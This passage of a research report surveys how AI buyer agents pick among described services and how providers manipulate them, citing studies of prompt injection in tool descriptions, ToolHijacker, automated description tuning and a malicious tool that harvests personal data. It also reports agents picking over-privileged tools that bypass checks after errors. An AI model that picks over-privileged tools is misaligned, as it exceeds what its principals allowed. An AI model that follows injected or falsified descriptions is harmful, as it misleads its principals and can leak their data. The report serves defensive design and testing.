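The keywords meta tag was a line in a web page's code where the owner could list the page's subjects. Search engines read it, but visitors normally didn't see it. According to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*, four of the seven major search crawlers supported the tag by mid-1997. Some owners filled it with misleading words or repeated the same word many times to rank higher. Lycos dropped the tag in 1998 and AltaVista in July 2002, which left Inktomi as the only major supporter.

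Google (2009) confirmed that its web search completely ignored the keywords meta tag and gave abuse of the tag as the reason. Google wrote that it "began disregarding" the tag many years earlier, but ClickZ reports that Google never supported it. The following month, a Yahoo executive said that his company had also stopped using the tag, and Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009) added that Microsoft's Bing didn't support it.

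A page's owner risked little by adding false keywords, because visitors didn't see them and an engine that relied on them would rank the page higher. But engines didn't need the keywords tag. They could use the page's visible text and, later, links from other sites, which are harder for an owner to control. The search companies could therefore solve the problem by ignoring the tag.

A buyer agent can likewise give a provider's statement no weight where it has better evidence. For example, a trial translation shows quality better than the word "accurate" in a description. But retention has no equivalent of the visible page, so an agent that ignores the provider's statement about it has nothing to use instead. Google sometimes shows a page owner's description, taken from a related tag, under a search result but does not use it for ranking. As a partial solution, an agent could similarly pass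 a self-declared statement on to its principal without letting it decide the choice.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers who submit a new app or an update to declare what data the app collects. The App Store shows their answers as a label, with a notice that Apple has not verified the information.

Recording what an app sends over the network isn't enough to tell whether its privacy label is true. Apple counts data as "collected" only if the developer or a partner can use it for longer than it takes to answer the request, and a researcher can see data leave the phone but not how long the recipient keeps it. Some developers may also not know what the ready-made code in their apps sends.

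Apple carries out audits and has said it can reject an app's updates or remove the app if its developer won't correct a false label. That penalty is heavier than any browser imposed under P3P, but a developer faces it only if somebody notices the error. Apps that disclose tracking stay in the store, as do older apps with no label, which carry a note that the developer has provided no details. Since the store doesn't block apps for honest answers, a filter like Internet Explorer's can't be the cause if some labels are inaccurate. Developers would more likely have mislabeled their apps out of ignorance, haste or a wish to look good to shoppers.

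### Where the comparison holds

A buyer agent that rewards self-declared answers recreates the main conditions of P3P. Providers write the statements, the statements affect how much business the providers get, and the principal rarely reads them. Copying has already reappeared in the official MCP registry, where many of the hints come from one publisher's template.

These percentages do not apply to disclosures by AI services. The 34% covers faulty codes only among sites that chose to send one, and nobody knows what share of P3P codes were untrue. The incentives also differ, because Internet Explorer evaluated each cookie separately and a site only had to pass the filter. A buyer agent compares rivals, which gives a provider a reason to improve an answer that is already acceptable, such as by declaring 5 days of retention instead of 30.

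Some of P3P's faults have simple remedies. A program that rejected any policy with a compulsory question unanswered would have rejected AMZN, HONK, DSP LAW and CAO PSA OUR without needing a language model. MCP partly addresses this problem by giving missing hints worst-case default values. Neither measure would have caught the O'Reilly code, which was complete and correctly written, but which thousands of sites copied whether or not it was true of them.

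Unlike Internet Explorer, a language model can interpret Google's sentence and conclude that the site has disclosed nothing. It can also compare a provider's coded answers with its written privacy policy, a task that Leon and colleagues considered impossible to automate in 2010 and did by hand for a few dozen sites. They found that the code on Hulu, a video service, indicated that cookies involved no identifiable data, while the written policy indicated that they might. A model could now check for such conflicts before every purchase, provided that a written policy exists, but agreement between the two would not show that either is accurate.

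Because language models can read prose, promotional wording can also influence them. If a site had added "trusted by leading banks" to its P3P code, Internet Explorer would have skipped the words as unknown tokens. A language model reads them and may rate the provider more favorably as a result.

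## How language models choose between described services

Slight differences in how two equivalent services are described can determine which one a language model picks, even when both descriptions are honest and neither praises the service. Builders need to know how large these effects are, because they could outweigh the effect of a risk disclosure.

### Changing one field at a time

In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment on how language models choose between described services. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks: sending an email, checking the weather, reporting a software issue, placing an order and opening a pull request (a proposed code change). Each model received a request and two, three or five tools, any of which could do the job.

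The tools differed in only one field, which was the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters (the inputs a tool accepts). The researchers used 50 requests per task and rotated the list so that each tool appeared equally often in each position. They recorded which tool the model called but did not run it.

To separate the effect of a field from the effect of position, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices from a list. It gives the probability that the language model picks the tool in position i:

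P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the version of the field under test (the more common name or layout, or the fuller description) and 0 if it has the alternative. The coefficient β measures the preference for that version, and γᵢ the advantage of position i over last place. The sum covers every tool on the list.

The median β for parameters was 3.82. Suppose one of three tools has the favoured parameters and position has no effect, so every γ is zero. That tool scores exp(3.82), or about 46, and the other two each score exp(0), or 1. The model therefore picks the favoured tool about 96% of the time (46/48), compared with 33% by chance.

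The table applies the same calculation to all four fields in the three-tool tests.

| Field that differs | Estimates clearly different from zero | Median size of those | Share for one favoured tool among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

Because the medians leave out estimates that could be zero, they overstate the usual effect of a tool's name, which rarely mattered. They may understate the effect of parameters, because some models picked the favoured layout too consistently for the researchers to estimate β precisely. In the issue-reporting task, each of the five models chose tools with separate inputs over tools that packed all inputs into one object in at least 93% of trials.

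All 21 clear effects of description favoured the version that explained the parameters. But in the email task, a fuller description helped mainly when few rivals had one. Gemini's coefficient was 3.50 when one tool in three had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did. The effect of a risk disclosure might also depend on how many rivals make one, so results from a test in which every candidate discloses may not hold in a registry where few do.

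Renaming a single field could greatly change how often models chose a tool. When an email tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1% to 10% of trials. With the name "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51%. The likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, while the request supplies an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools almost removed the difference.

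The misleading name even led some models to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. In another test, the request asked for a copy to be sent to a second person, which only one of the two tools could do. All five models picked that tool every time when its address field was called "to". When the field was called "recipient_id", GPT, Claude and DeepSeek picked the tool in only 53% to 67% of trials.

Li and colleagues' results are relevant to the design of risk fields, although their study did not vary any. A buyer that asks providers for a retention period should call the field something like "document_retention_days" and explain it in the same words for every candidate. A name such as "data_policy_id" could make a model misjudge a service whose retention period is acceptable.

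### Order, familiarity and the first reply

When the tools differed only in name, the order in which they were listed often decided the choice. In the order-placing task, all five models picked the first of two tools in 92% to 100% of such trials. A strong preference for one tool's parameters can outweigh the effect of order, but being listed second still weakens that tool's advantage. In a two-tool email test where all four fields varied, being listed first added between 0.71 and 2.46 to a tool's advantage, on the same scale as β, for the four models with precise estimates. If a tool with a 3.82 advantage is listed second and being first adds 2.46, its odds of being chosen fall from 46 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

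Models also favour particular services regardless of their position in the list. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable services from the marketplace RapidAPI. The researchers gave each model 100 requests per group and ran each request five times, so that every service headed the list once. An unbiased model would pick each service 20% of the time. The researchers measured bias as the share of choices that would have to change to produce that even split. If one service received 60% of the choices and the other four received 10% each, the bias would be 0.4.

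On average, the bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias towards particular positions ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's two results fit a wider pattern in which models relied more on position when they had no strong favourite.

The best predictor of a service's share of models' choices was how closely its description matched the request, but the seven features measured explained less than 40% of the variation. A model's familiarity with a service may explain some of the rest, since further training on text about one service raised its share of Qwen3-8B's choices from 0.6% to about 12%. A well-known provider may therefore have an advantage that does not appear in its description.

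Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model lists the services that can do the task and a program picks one at random. This is fair to equivalent providers, but it would ignore differences in risk unless an earlier step had removed the services with unacceptable risk.

Shopping experiments provide evidence on how models weigh several facts at once. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents bought products from a mock online shop. The researchers randomised each product's position and labels and varied its price, rating and number of reviews. They fitted a conditional logit model to about 11,600 choices by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

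All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated products with more reviews, but position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the products appeared in a structured text list instead of on a web page, which is closer to what a buyer agent gets from a registry. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

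The researchers assigned the shop's "Overall Pick" label at random, but it still raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT and 43% with Gemini. So a short structured statement can change a model's choice, at least when it appears to come from someone other than the seller.

In some purchases, a buyer agent may also ask several providers for offers after searching a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated this with agents for customers and agents for restaurants or building contractors. When the search results contained three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked from the three positions about equally often. But every model strongly favoured the first business to reply with an offer. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers almost never won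 in most conditions. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third ones.

Showing agents more search results also reduced consumer welfare, which Bansal and colleagues measured as the value of meeting the customer's needs minus the price paid. When they increased the number of results from three to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they were shown. An agent that accepts the first adequate offer will not compare the risk disclosures of providers that reply later.

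Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the same biases have appeared in newer ones. A poster from the shopping project, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), reports that position effects still vary between Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and that the shop's endorsement still helps the products it endorses.

More reasoning may reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort. Li and colleagues had switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the position effects they found may be larger than those in an agent that reasons before choosing. A builder who lowers reasoning effort to save money may bring the bias back.

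Familiarity matters in the newest models too, at least when they recommend products. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, models tend to recommend their own makers' coding agents. Anthropic's Fable and Opus favour Claude Code, and OpenAI's Sol and Astra favour Codex. Exceptions included GPT models that recommended Claude. All the leading models surveyed had the same first choice in 28 of 161 product categories, which could reflect quality as much as bias. Recommending a product is also a different task from choosing among supplied descriptions.

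### Whether stated risk changes the choice

Almost no experiments have tested whether agents give weight to a provider's stated risks. The closest ones concern privilege, meaning how much power a tool has over a system or its data.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to a standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted the tasks in which a model used a more powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

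Six of the models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B but under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it turned to one after trying a single standard tool, and in 35 tasks it did so after trying two.

In those tests, the models had to infer a tool's power from its description. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and stated the risk explicitly, adding a note to each description with a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. As a control, notes in the same format gave a typical response time instead.

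The privilege notes reduced the premature use of powerful tools in every model that had a measurable problem. The largest reduction was 19.3 percentage points, which halved that model's rate. The response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the content of the notes, not just to extra text.

On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each standard one had failed once, even though retrying a standard tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary was more effective. The share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models, and the best result went from 18.8% to 51.1%. A builder should therefore show the agent the disclosure and also tell it what to do about the stated risk.

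These results are encouraging, but the conditions were better than a buyer agent would find in a public registry. The researchers labelled every tool on one scale and explained the scale to the model. No tool came from a provider with a reason to understate its risk, and the safer tools did not cost more. The labels also concerned power, which is easier to infer from a description than what happens to a customer's documents.

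No published experiment appears to have varied a retention period, a privacy promise or a stated failure rate between rival services and measured how an agent's choice changed. Parkinson and colleagues also found no evaluation of whether agents use MCP's hints. The star ratings in the shopping study are the closest thing to a reliability field, but they come from customers, not the provider.

A disclosure may not reach the model, because an application may pass on only the four fields that Li and colleagues varied. People may not see it either. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers knew of no client that showed the hints when asking a person to approve a call, or that offered a way to filter tools by hint. A provider could therefore fill in every hint correctly without affecting which service is chosen.

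The shortlist may also lean towards riskier tools. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) gave 6,108 tools a risk level from one to five. It found that ranking tools by relevance alone put substantially more high-risk tools on the shortlist than ranking them by both relevance and risk.

### How an agent can misread a true disclosure

A model can receive an accurate disclosure and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Nobody has measured how often buyer agents make the following mistakes, but the disclosure formats allow all of them.

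An agent may treat a missing value as a safe one, even though MCP defaults to the worst case. If one tool is marked "destructive: yes" and another has no marking, the model may rate the second as safer. Internet Explorer similarly treated missing P3P tokens as safe. The application can reduce this risk by writing "not stated" wherever a provider has left a field blank.

A hint can also be true without guaranteeing what the agent needs. The description of a tool that fetches web pages may correctly label it read-only, because the tool changes nothing. But if an agent puts a line from a confidential contract into the web address it requests, it sends that line to whoever runs the site. An agent that takes "read-only" to mean "safe" will approve the call.

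It is easy to compare numbers even when they come from different tests. Parkinson and colleagues asked an independent rater to score 150 of their tools. The rater's privilege class matched the study's for 82% of them, and the two sets of cost scores differed by an average of 1.14 points on the ten-point scale. If one assessor gives a cost score of 3 and another gives a 4, the difference may therefore come only from the assessors. Accuracy figures are even harder to compare when two translation companies report 92% and 95% on documents they chose themselves. An agent should rank services by their scores only if the scores come from the same version of the same test.

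Finally, an agent may judge a service to be riskier because it discloses a risk. In the translation job, a model might choose a rival over Provider B only because Provider B declares its 30-day retention period and the rival does not mention retention.

The shopping study offers some evidence that a disclosure can put the seller who makes it at a disadvantage. A "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, even though the researchers had assigned the tags at random, so they carried no information about the product. The effect was small, and a buyer in a real shop may be right to be wary of advertisements.

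### Testing a buyer agent

A builder can measure these biases directly by borrowing the researchers' method. For the translation job, a basic test might go as follows:

1. Write three descriptions that are identical except for a meaningless name. Run 50 differently worded requests with the list in each of its six possible orders, which makes 300 trials. Count how often the agent picks each position.
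2. Change one field in one description, for example by replacing "30 days" with "0 days" under retention. Repeat the 300 trials and count how often the agent picks that provider.
3. Delete the field from that description and run the trials again. This shows whether the agent treats a missing answer as better or worse than an unfavourable one.
4. Replace the retention field with something irrelevant in the same format, such as the number of days since the company's last office move. If the choices change as much as they did in the second step, the agent is responding to the numbers and not to the risk.

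With no bias, each position or provider should be chosen in about 100 of the 300 trials. Chance alone can shift a share by about 5 percentage points in either direction, and somewhat more if the agent tends to answer repeated requests the same way. With only 60 trials, the margin is about 12 points, so only a strong bias would be detectable.

Suppose an agent chooses the provider offering zero retention in 180 trials and each of the other two in 60. The odds of it choosing the first provider over either rival are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a β of about 1.1. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, explaining the parameters in a description had a median effect of 1.72. If the same held for this agent, a rival that kept documents for 30 days could more than offset the disadvantage of its retention policy by describing its inputs better.

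The builder can also work out how much more the agent will pay for a safer answer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* models choice using the logarithm of price, so dividing a label's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient and taking the exponential gives the price ratio at which the two effects cancel. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients were 1.060 for the "Overall Pick" label and −1.623 for price. The ratio is exp(1.060/1.623), or about 1.92, so a seller with the label could charge 92% more without losing sales. If a similar test showed that an agent would pay only 5% more for zero retention when its principal would pay 50% more, the agent would be giving retention too little weight.

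The test should use the same prompt, reasoning effort and search software as the working agent. It should also include a temporary failure of the first service and some delayed replies, since both changed agents' behaviour in the experiments. Parkinson and colleagues paid about $118 for 13,600 runs on hosted models, less than a cent each, though a stronger model that reasons at length will cost more. The builder should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, because the shopping researchers found that a model update could drastically shift sales among products that had not changed.

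## Recognising descriptions written to win the choice

A provider can test a buyer agent the same way its builder does, then publish whichever description the agent chooses most often, without changing the service. Some providers will do this honestly, but others will find that a false statement or a planted instruction works better.

### From advertising to attack

In the translation job from the earlier sections, a provider could try to win the contract in any of these ways:

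- Emphasis: it describes its legal expertise at length and its slow delivery in half a line.
- Unsupported figures: it states an accuracy of 98% without naming a test.
- False capabilities: it lists Hungarian, which it cannot translate.
- Understated risk: it declares that it keeps no documents, although it keeps them for 30 days.
- Instructions aimed at the choosing model: it addresses the model directly and tells it which service to select.
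- Instructions aimed at an automated checker: it adds text meant to make a screening program approve the description.

Emphasis in a service's description is ordinary advertising. Instructions to a model or a checker are attacks, because they are meant to replace the reader's judgement instead of informing it. Claims about figures, capabilities and retention periods are harder to classify, since the same sentence may be true of one provider and false of another. A careful reader can often tell whether a passage describes the service or gives instructions about the decision, but usually needs outside evidence to tell whether the description is true.

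A rise in selection rate doesn't prove manipulation. Models also choose tools more often when their descriptions explain the inputs properly, as a conscientious provider's would. A provider that tests ten truthful descriptions and keeps the most successful one hasn't lied, though it may win jobs from an equally good rival that wrote only one.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who surveyed public agent cards, count exaggerated claims such as "industry-leading", unsupported performance figures and comparisons with rivals as attempts to manipulate ranking. This is a strict standard, since many honest companies write this way. People have learned to discount such language, but language models often don't, which is the argument for a stricter standard in agent cards.

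### How far wording alone can go

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each with one tool that could do the job. They added a copy of each tool with an edited description, showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded how often it called each version correctly.

The most elaborate edit to a tool's description added claims about its superiority, maintenance and popularity, along with an endorsement, a usage example and longer text. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was about 11 to 1.

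A single sentence that called the tool the best and urged its use produced much of this effect, with ratios of 7.5 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 7.8 to 1 for Qwen. Claiming that the tool was actively maintained gave 4.3 to 1 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to 1 for Qwen. Mentioning a famous company or person helped somewhat with GPT-4.1 and hardly at all with Qwen, and a more professional tone made little difference with either.

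The researchers then tried the edits on ten models, most of them small. On average, the models used the tool with the assertive sentence in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%, an elevenfold advantage. The combined edit did less well, at 56.3% to 18.3%, so its twelvefold advantage does not generalise. Reasoning did not protect OpenAI's o4-mini, which never correctly used the original when the rival had the assertive sentence.

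GPT-4.1 handled 81.0% of the requests correctly when the two descriptions were identical and 80.6% when one had the combined edit, so a user who looked only at results would not have noticed a difference. Because both tools worked equally well, the edit harmed only the provider of the unedited one.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) automated the search for a winning description. They followed Blankenstein and colleagues in using ten groups of five interchangeable services. A language model rewrote one service's name and description for up to ten rounds, using feedback on how often the agent chose each version. The researchers compare this to A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page and keeps the one that performs best.

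The average selection rate rose from about 20%, the rate expected by chance, to 82% with DeepSeek's chat model, 74% with gpt-oss-20B and 34% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are slightly inflated because they record the best round for each tool, and some rounds do well by luck. When the provider could not see users' requests or rivals' descriptions, the rate still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% when it was fully informed.

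Sneh and colleagues also retested a shortened version of Faghih and colleagues' combined edit. Adding the same text to every target tool beat the automated search on five of the six models and reached 89% with Grok 3 Mini. A provider can therefore distort a choice without skill or computing power, at least with models of that generation.

As a defence, the researchers had the agent's own model rewrite every description in neutral language before it chose. With Grok, this cut the fixed text's selection rate from 89% to 23%, close to chance. It worked less well against the automated descriptions, which were still chosen 63% of the time with gpt-oss-20B and 49% with DeepSeek. A provider that tested its wording against the rewriting agent regained some of the lost selections, reaching 60% with DeepSeek. Neutral rewriting removes enthusiastic language but keeps factual claims, whether or not they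 are true.

### When the favoured tool is hostile

The same techniques can promote a harmful tool. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve a malicious tool's name, description and input fields until agents readily called it. The text contained no instructions to the agent. They tested the attack in ten simulated workplaces, including finance and healthcare, where they gave each agent an invented person's details and told it not to disclose them.

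When the attacker knew the field of work and the tools available, agents called the malicious tool in 81% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Without that knowledge, the rate was 83% with Gemma 3 27B, 39% with Qwen2.5 32B and 23% with GPT-4o-mini. An attacker gains a lot from knowing which jobs it wants to intercept, and a public registry supplies much of that information.

In nearly every call, the agent also gave the tool the personal details specified in its input fields. The agents still completed 97% to nearly 100% of their tasks with three of the models and 86% with GPT-4o-mini. Telling the agents to reject tools that looked hostile lowered the informed attacker's success rate by less than seven percentage points.

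Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, more directly planted instructions in a tool's description. Their method, ToolHijacker, aims to get the tool through both the search stage and the final choice. The attacker cannot see the target system, so it prepares the text on a stand-in with its own search software, language model and tool library. *ToolFlood* (2026) points out that the attack can fail more often when the stand-in differs from the real target.

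Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) later retested both attacks in *Spoofing the Toolbox*. They prepared descriptions on the older Llama 3.3 70B and tried them on other models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. The agent saw ten tools, including an honest one that suited the request and a malicious imitation of it. An agent with no preference between these two would pick the imitation at most about half the time. They also asked people to rank an honest description and five malicious ones from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6).

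| Type of description | Imitation chosen, GPT-5 | Imitation chosen, Qwen3.8-27B | Average rank given by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising language applied by fixed rules | 36–51% | 25–34% | 3.90 |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 64–67% | 51–74% | 3.81 |
| ToolHijacker | 81–89% | 62–72% | 2.68 |
| Dai and colleagues' own method | 90–92% | 75% | 4.00 |
| Honest description | Not applicable | Not applicable | 4.03 |

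ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack both remain effective, and using a different target model from the one on which the attacker prepared the text does not reliably prevent them. On one of two collections of test tasks, ToolHijacker succeeded 75% of the time on Llama 3.3, the model used to prepare the text. It succeeded 43% of the time on an older Qwen coding model and 81% of the time on GPT-5.

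Models chose descriptions with advertising language no more often than chance. This was also true of the older Llama 3.3, which chose them 43% to 45% of the time, so newer models have not necessarily become harder to influence. A more likely explanation is that the fixed rules produced milder claims than the assertive sentence Faghih and colleagues tested. Dai and colleagues did not retest that sentence or ToolTweak, whose published figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

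A person who approves tool calls can catch a crude instruction but has little chance of spotting a polished description that reads like any other (see the last column of the table). People found ToolHijacker's descriptions suspicious because they contained blatant commands. They ranked the descriptions from Dai and colleagues' method almost the same as the honest one, although those descriptions misled GPT-5 most often.

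There is less evidence on A2A agent cards. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite of six attacks covering every stage of an A2A exchange. Two of them concern cards, and get the attacker's agent admitted either by spoofing a card or by cloaking the agent's capabilities. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, a 2026 conference paper by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar showed in a testbed that a manipulated card can redirect a buyer agent to an address the attacker controls. Both papers show that attacks through cards are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a deployed buyer agent.

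### What public agent cards contain

To see whether anyone does this in practice, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues examined the 310 valid cards from their probe of 36.1 million domains. They grouped the possible manipulations into ten types, based on these cards and earlier prompt injection research.

| Aim | Type | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | Explicit instructions to the choosing model |
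| | Ranking manipulation | Exaggeration, unsupported figures or slanted comparisons |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Text meant to obtain a favourable verdict from a checker |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
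| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters or unusual encodings that disguise text |
| | Context pollution | A mass of harmless text around an instruction |
| | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere unexpected |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing, contradictory or ambiguous fields |

No type specifically covers understated risk. The closest matches for a provider that conceals what it does with documents would be skill deception or metadata gaps.

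Two annotators read all the cards independently and then settled their disagreements. They labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrency markets. Its description was ordinary marketing text, including an accuracy figure of 94.7%, except for a statement in the middle that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for a certain kind of request. The statement is phrased as an opinion rather than a command, so a program that searches for commands could easily miss it. Whoever wrote it may have thought of it as search engine optimisation, which is another reason intent is a poor test.

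The annotators agreed on 300 of the 310 cards, but most of those were plainly benign. At least one annotator called 32 cards suspicious, and both did so for only 22 of them. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. Even two people working from the same written criteria could not draw a consistent line between marketing and manipulation, so a builder should not expect an automated checker to find one. (How well such checkers perform is a subject for the next section.)

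Finding one malicious card in 310 is only limited evidence that such cards are rare. Even if the cards were a random sample, the true share of malicious ones could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.8%, and the sample was not random because the probe missed private cards. The annotators also judged only the text, so they would have counted a card as benign if it politely but falsely declared that its agent deletes every document.

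The count also reflects how little providers could gain from manipulating their cards, since few buyer agents choose among unfamiliar public agents. Websites had a stronger reason to send false privacy codes to Internet Explorer, because the browser was already blocking their cookies. If agents begin to send paid work to the providers with the most appealing cards, the early count will be a poor guide to what providers write.

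Providers that manipulate their descriptions could win a share of the work much larger than their share of the registry. Suppose 1% of providers do this and each shortlist holds five providers drawn at random. About 4.9% of shortlists will then include at least one manipulator. If a manipulator wins 82% of those choices, as the average target did with DeepSeek in the ToolTweak experiment, manipulators will receive about 4% of all jobs. The figure would be higher if search software favoured their descriptions.

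Suspicious text also appears to be uncommon among MCP tools. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries. They ran a detection program on the servers from registries that only link to servers hosted elsewhere. It flagged 18 servers for their tool descriptions and 833 for exploitable flaws in their code. But the program looked for misleading wording, so it would not catch a false statement that was plainly worded.

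### Why a false "no" is harder to notice

Exaggerated capability claims make a description longer and use recognisable language, and customers can often test them. If a provider claims to translate Hungarian but returns nonsense, the customer complains or goes elsewhere.

A false answer in a risk field is much harder to spot than persuasive wording. Asked whether their service keeps documents, an honest provider and a dishonest one can both answer "no", and neither a person nor a program can tell which answer is false by reading them. Rewriting every description in neutral language doesn't help, because "no" is already neutral. Fixed answers protect a buyer agent against planted instructions, but they also remove the stylistic clues that might have exposed a dishonest provider.

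The quality of the work doesn't reveal the lie either. The company in the translation example could receive 10,000 excellent translations from a provider that secretly kept every contract. In simulation, the Attractive Metadata Attack leaked private details while nearly all the tasks succeeded. A dishonest provider would therefore do as well as an honest one on customer ratings and completion rates, and perhaps better if selling the data let it charge less.

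*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that applications may approve read-only tools automatically. A provider that falsely marks its tool as read-only could therefore avoid human review of the call, besides getting the tool chosen.

Whether the lie works depends on how much weight agents give to risk labels. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five open-weight models. Each of 55 tasks required a personal fact, such as the terminal where a traveller's flight would arrive. The agent could ask the user, consult a public page or open a private account. All three gave the same answer, but the private account also exposed unrelated details such as a passport number. The researchers put the sources in every possible order and analysed 3,300 completed runs per model in each condition.

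| What the agent received | Runs in which it opened the private source |
|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 30.0% |
| An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 28.9% |
| A label rating each source's intrusiveness | 22.7% |
| Both the instruction and the labels | 14.9% |

The labels changed behaviour in all five models, though by only 3.6 percentage points in Gemma 4 when they appeared without the instruction. The researchers wrote the labels and the labels were accurate, so the table does not directly measure what a dishonest provider could gain. Adding the labels reduced the use of private sources by about 7 points when the agent had no instruction, and by 14 points when it did. This suggests that the more weight an agent gives a risk label, the more a provider could gain by falsifying it. A builder who tells the agent to act on disclosures therefore has a greater need to check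 them.

The other direct evidence on risk fields comes from the privilege experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which the researchers also wrote the labels. The experiments by Faghih, Sneh, Shi, Dai and their colleagues show that providers can win choices by changing general descriptions, but none tested the effect of changing only a declared risk. Mo and colleagues' attack also works through general descriptions, but its results are relevant to risk fields because they show how harm can occur even when the task succeeds.

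The twelvefold effect is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a service would gain by stating a false retention period. A single false value could have a much smaller effect, particularly if the agent's principal has not asked it to consider retention. But even a modest advantage may be enough to make lying worthwhile when the lie takes no effort to write and is unlikely to be discovered.

A closer reading will expose a false "no" only if something else in the description conflicts with it. For example, a provider might declare that it keeps no documents and, a few lines later, offer to resend any translation from the past month.

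## Checking a disclosure before use and after each change

A program can detect contradictions in a description, and a buyer can run several other checks before its agent sends anything confidential. The easiest need only the description, while others need the provider's code or a trial of the service. Services change after they pass, so the buyer has to repeat some checks.

### Format and contradictions

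A format check confirms that a description has the fields its standard requires. The first layer of SECCARD, a system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built to screen A2A agent cards, checks that the file is readable and contains the eight compulsory fields. This removes error pages and broken files with almost no computation, but it let through the card that described its own agent, Einstein, as the top recommendation.

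Checking that a disclosure has a valid format reveals little about risk because the required fields mostly describe what the service is and what it does. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub. Every tool had the required name, description and input schema, but only 325 had annotations, and only 7% of the descriptions contained security information such as limits on access. A format check is more useful on the buyer's own questionnaire, where a program can reject an answer about data retention if it is blank or past its expiry date.

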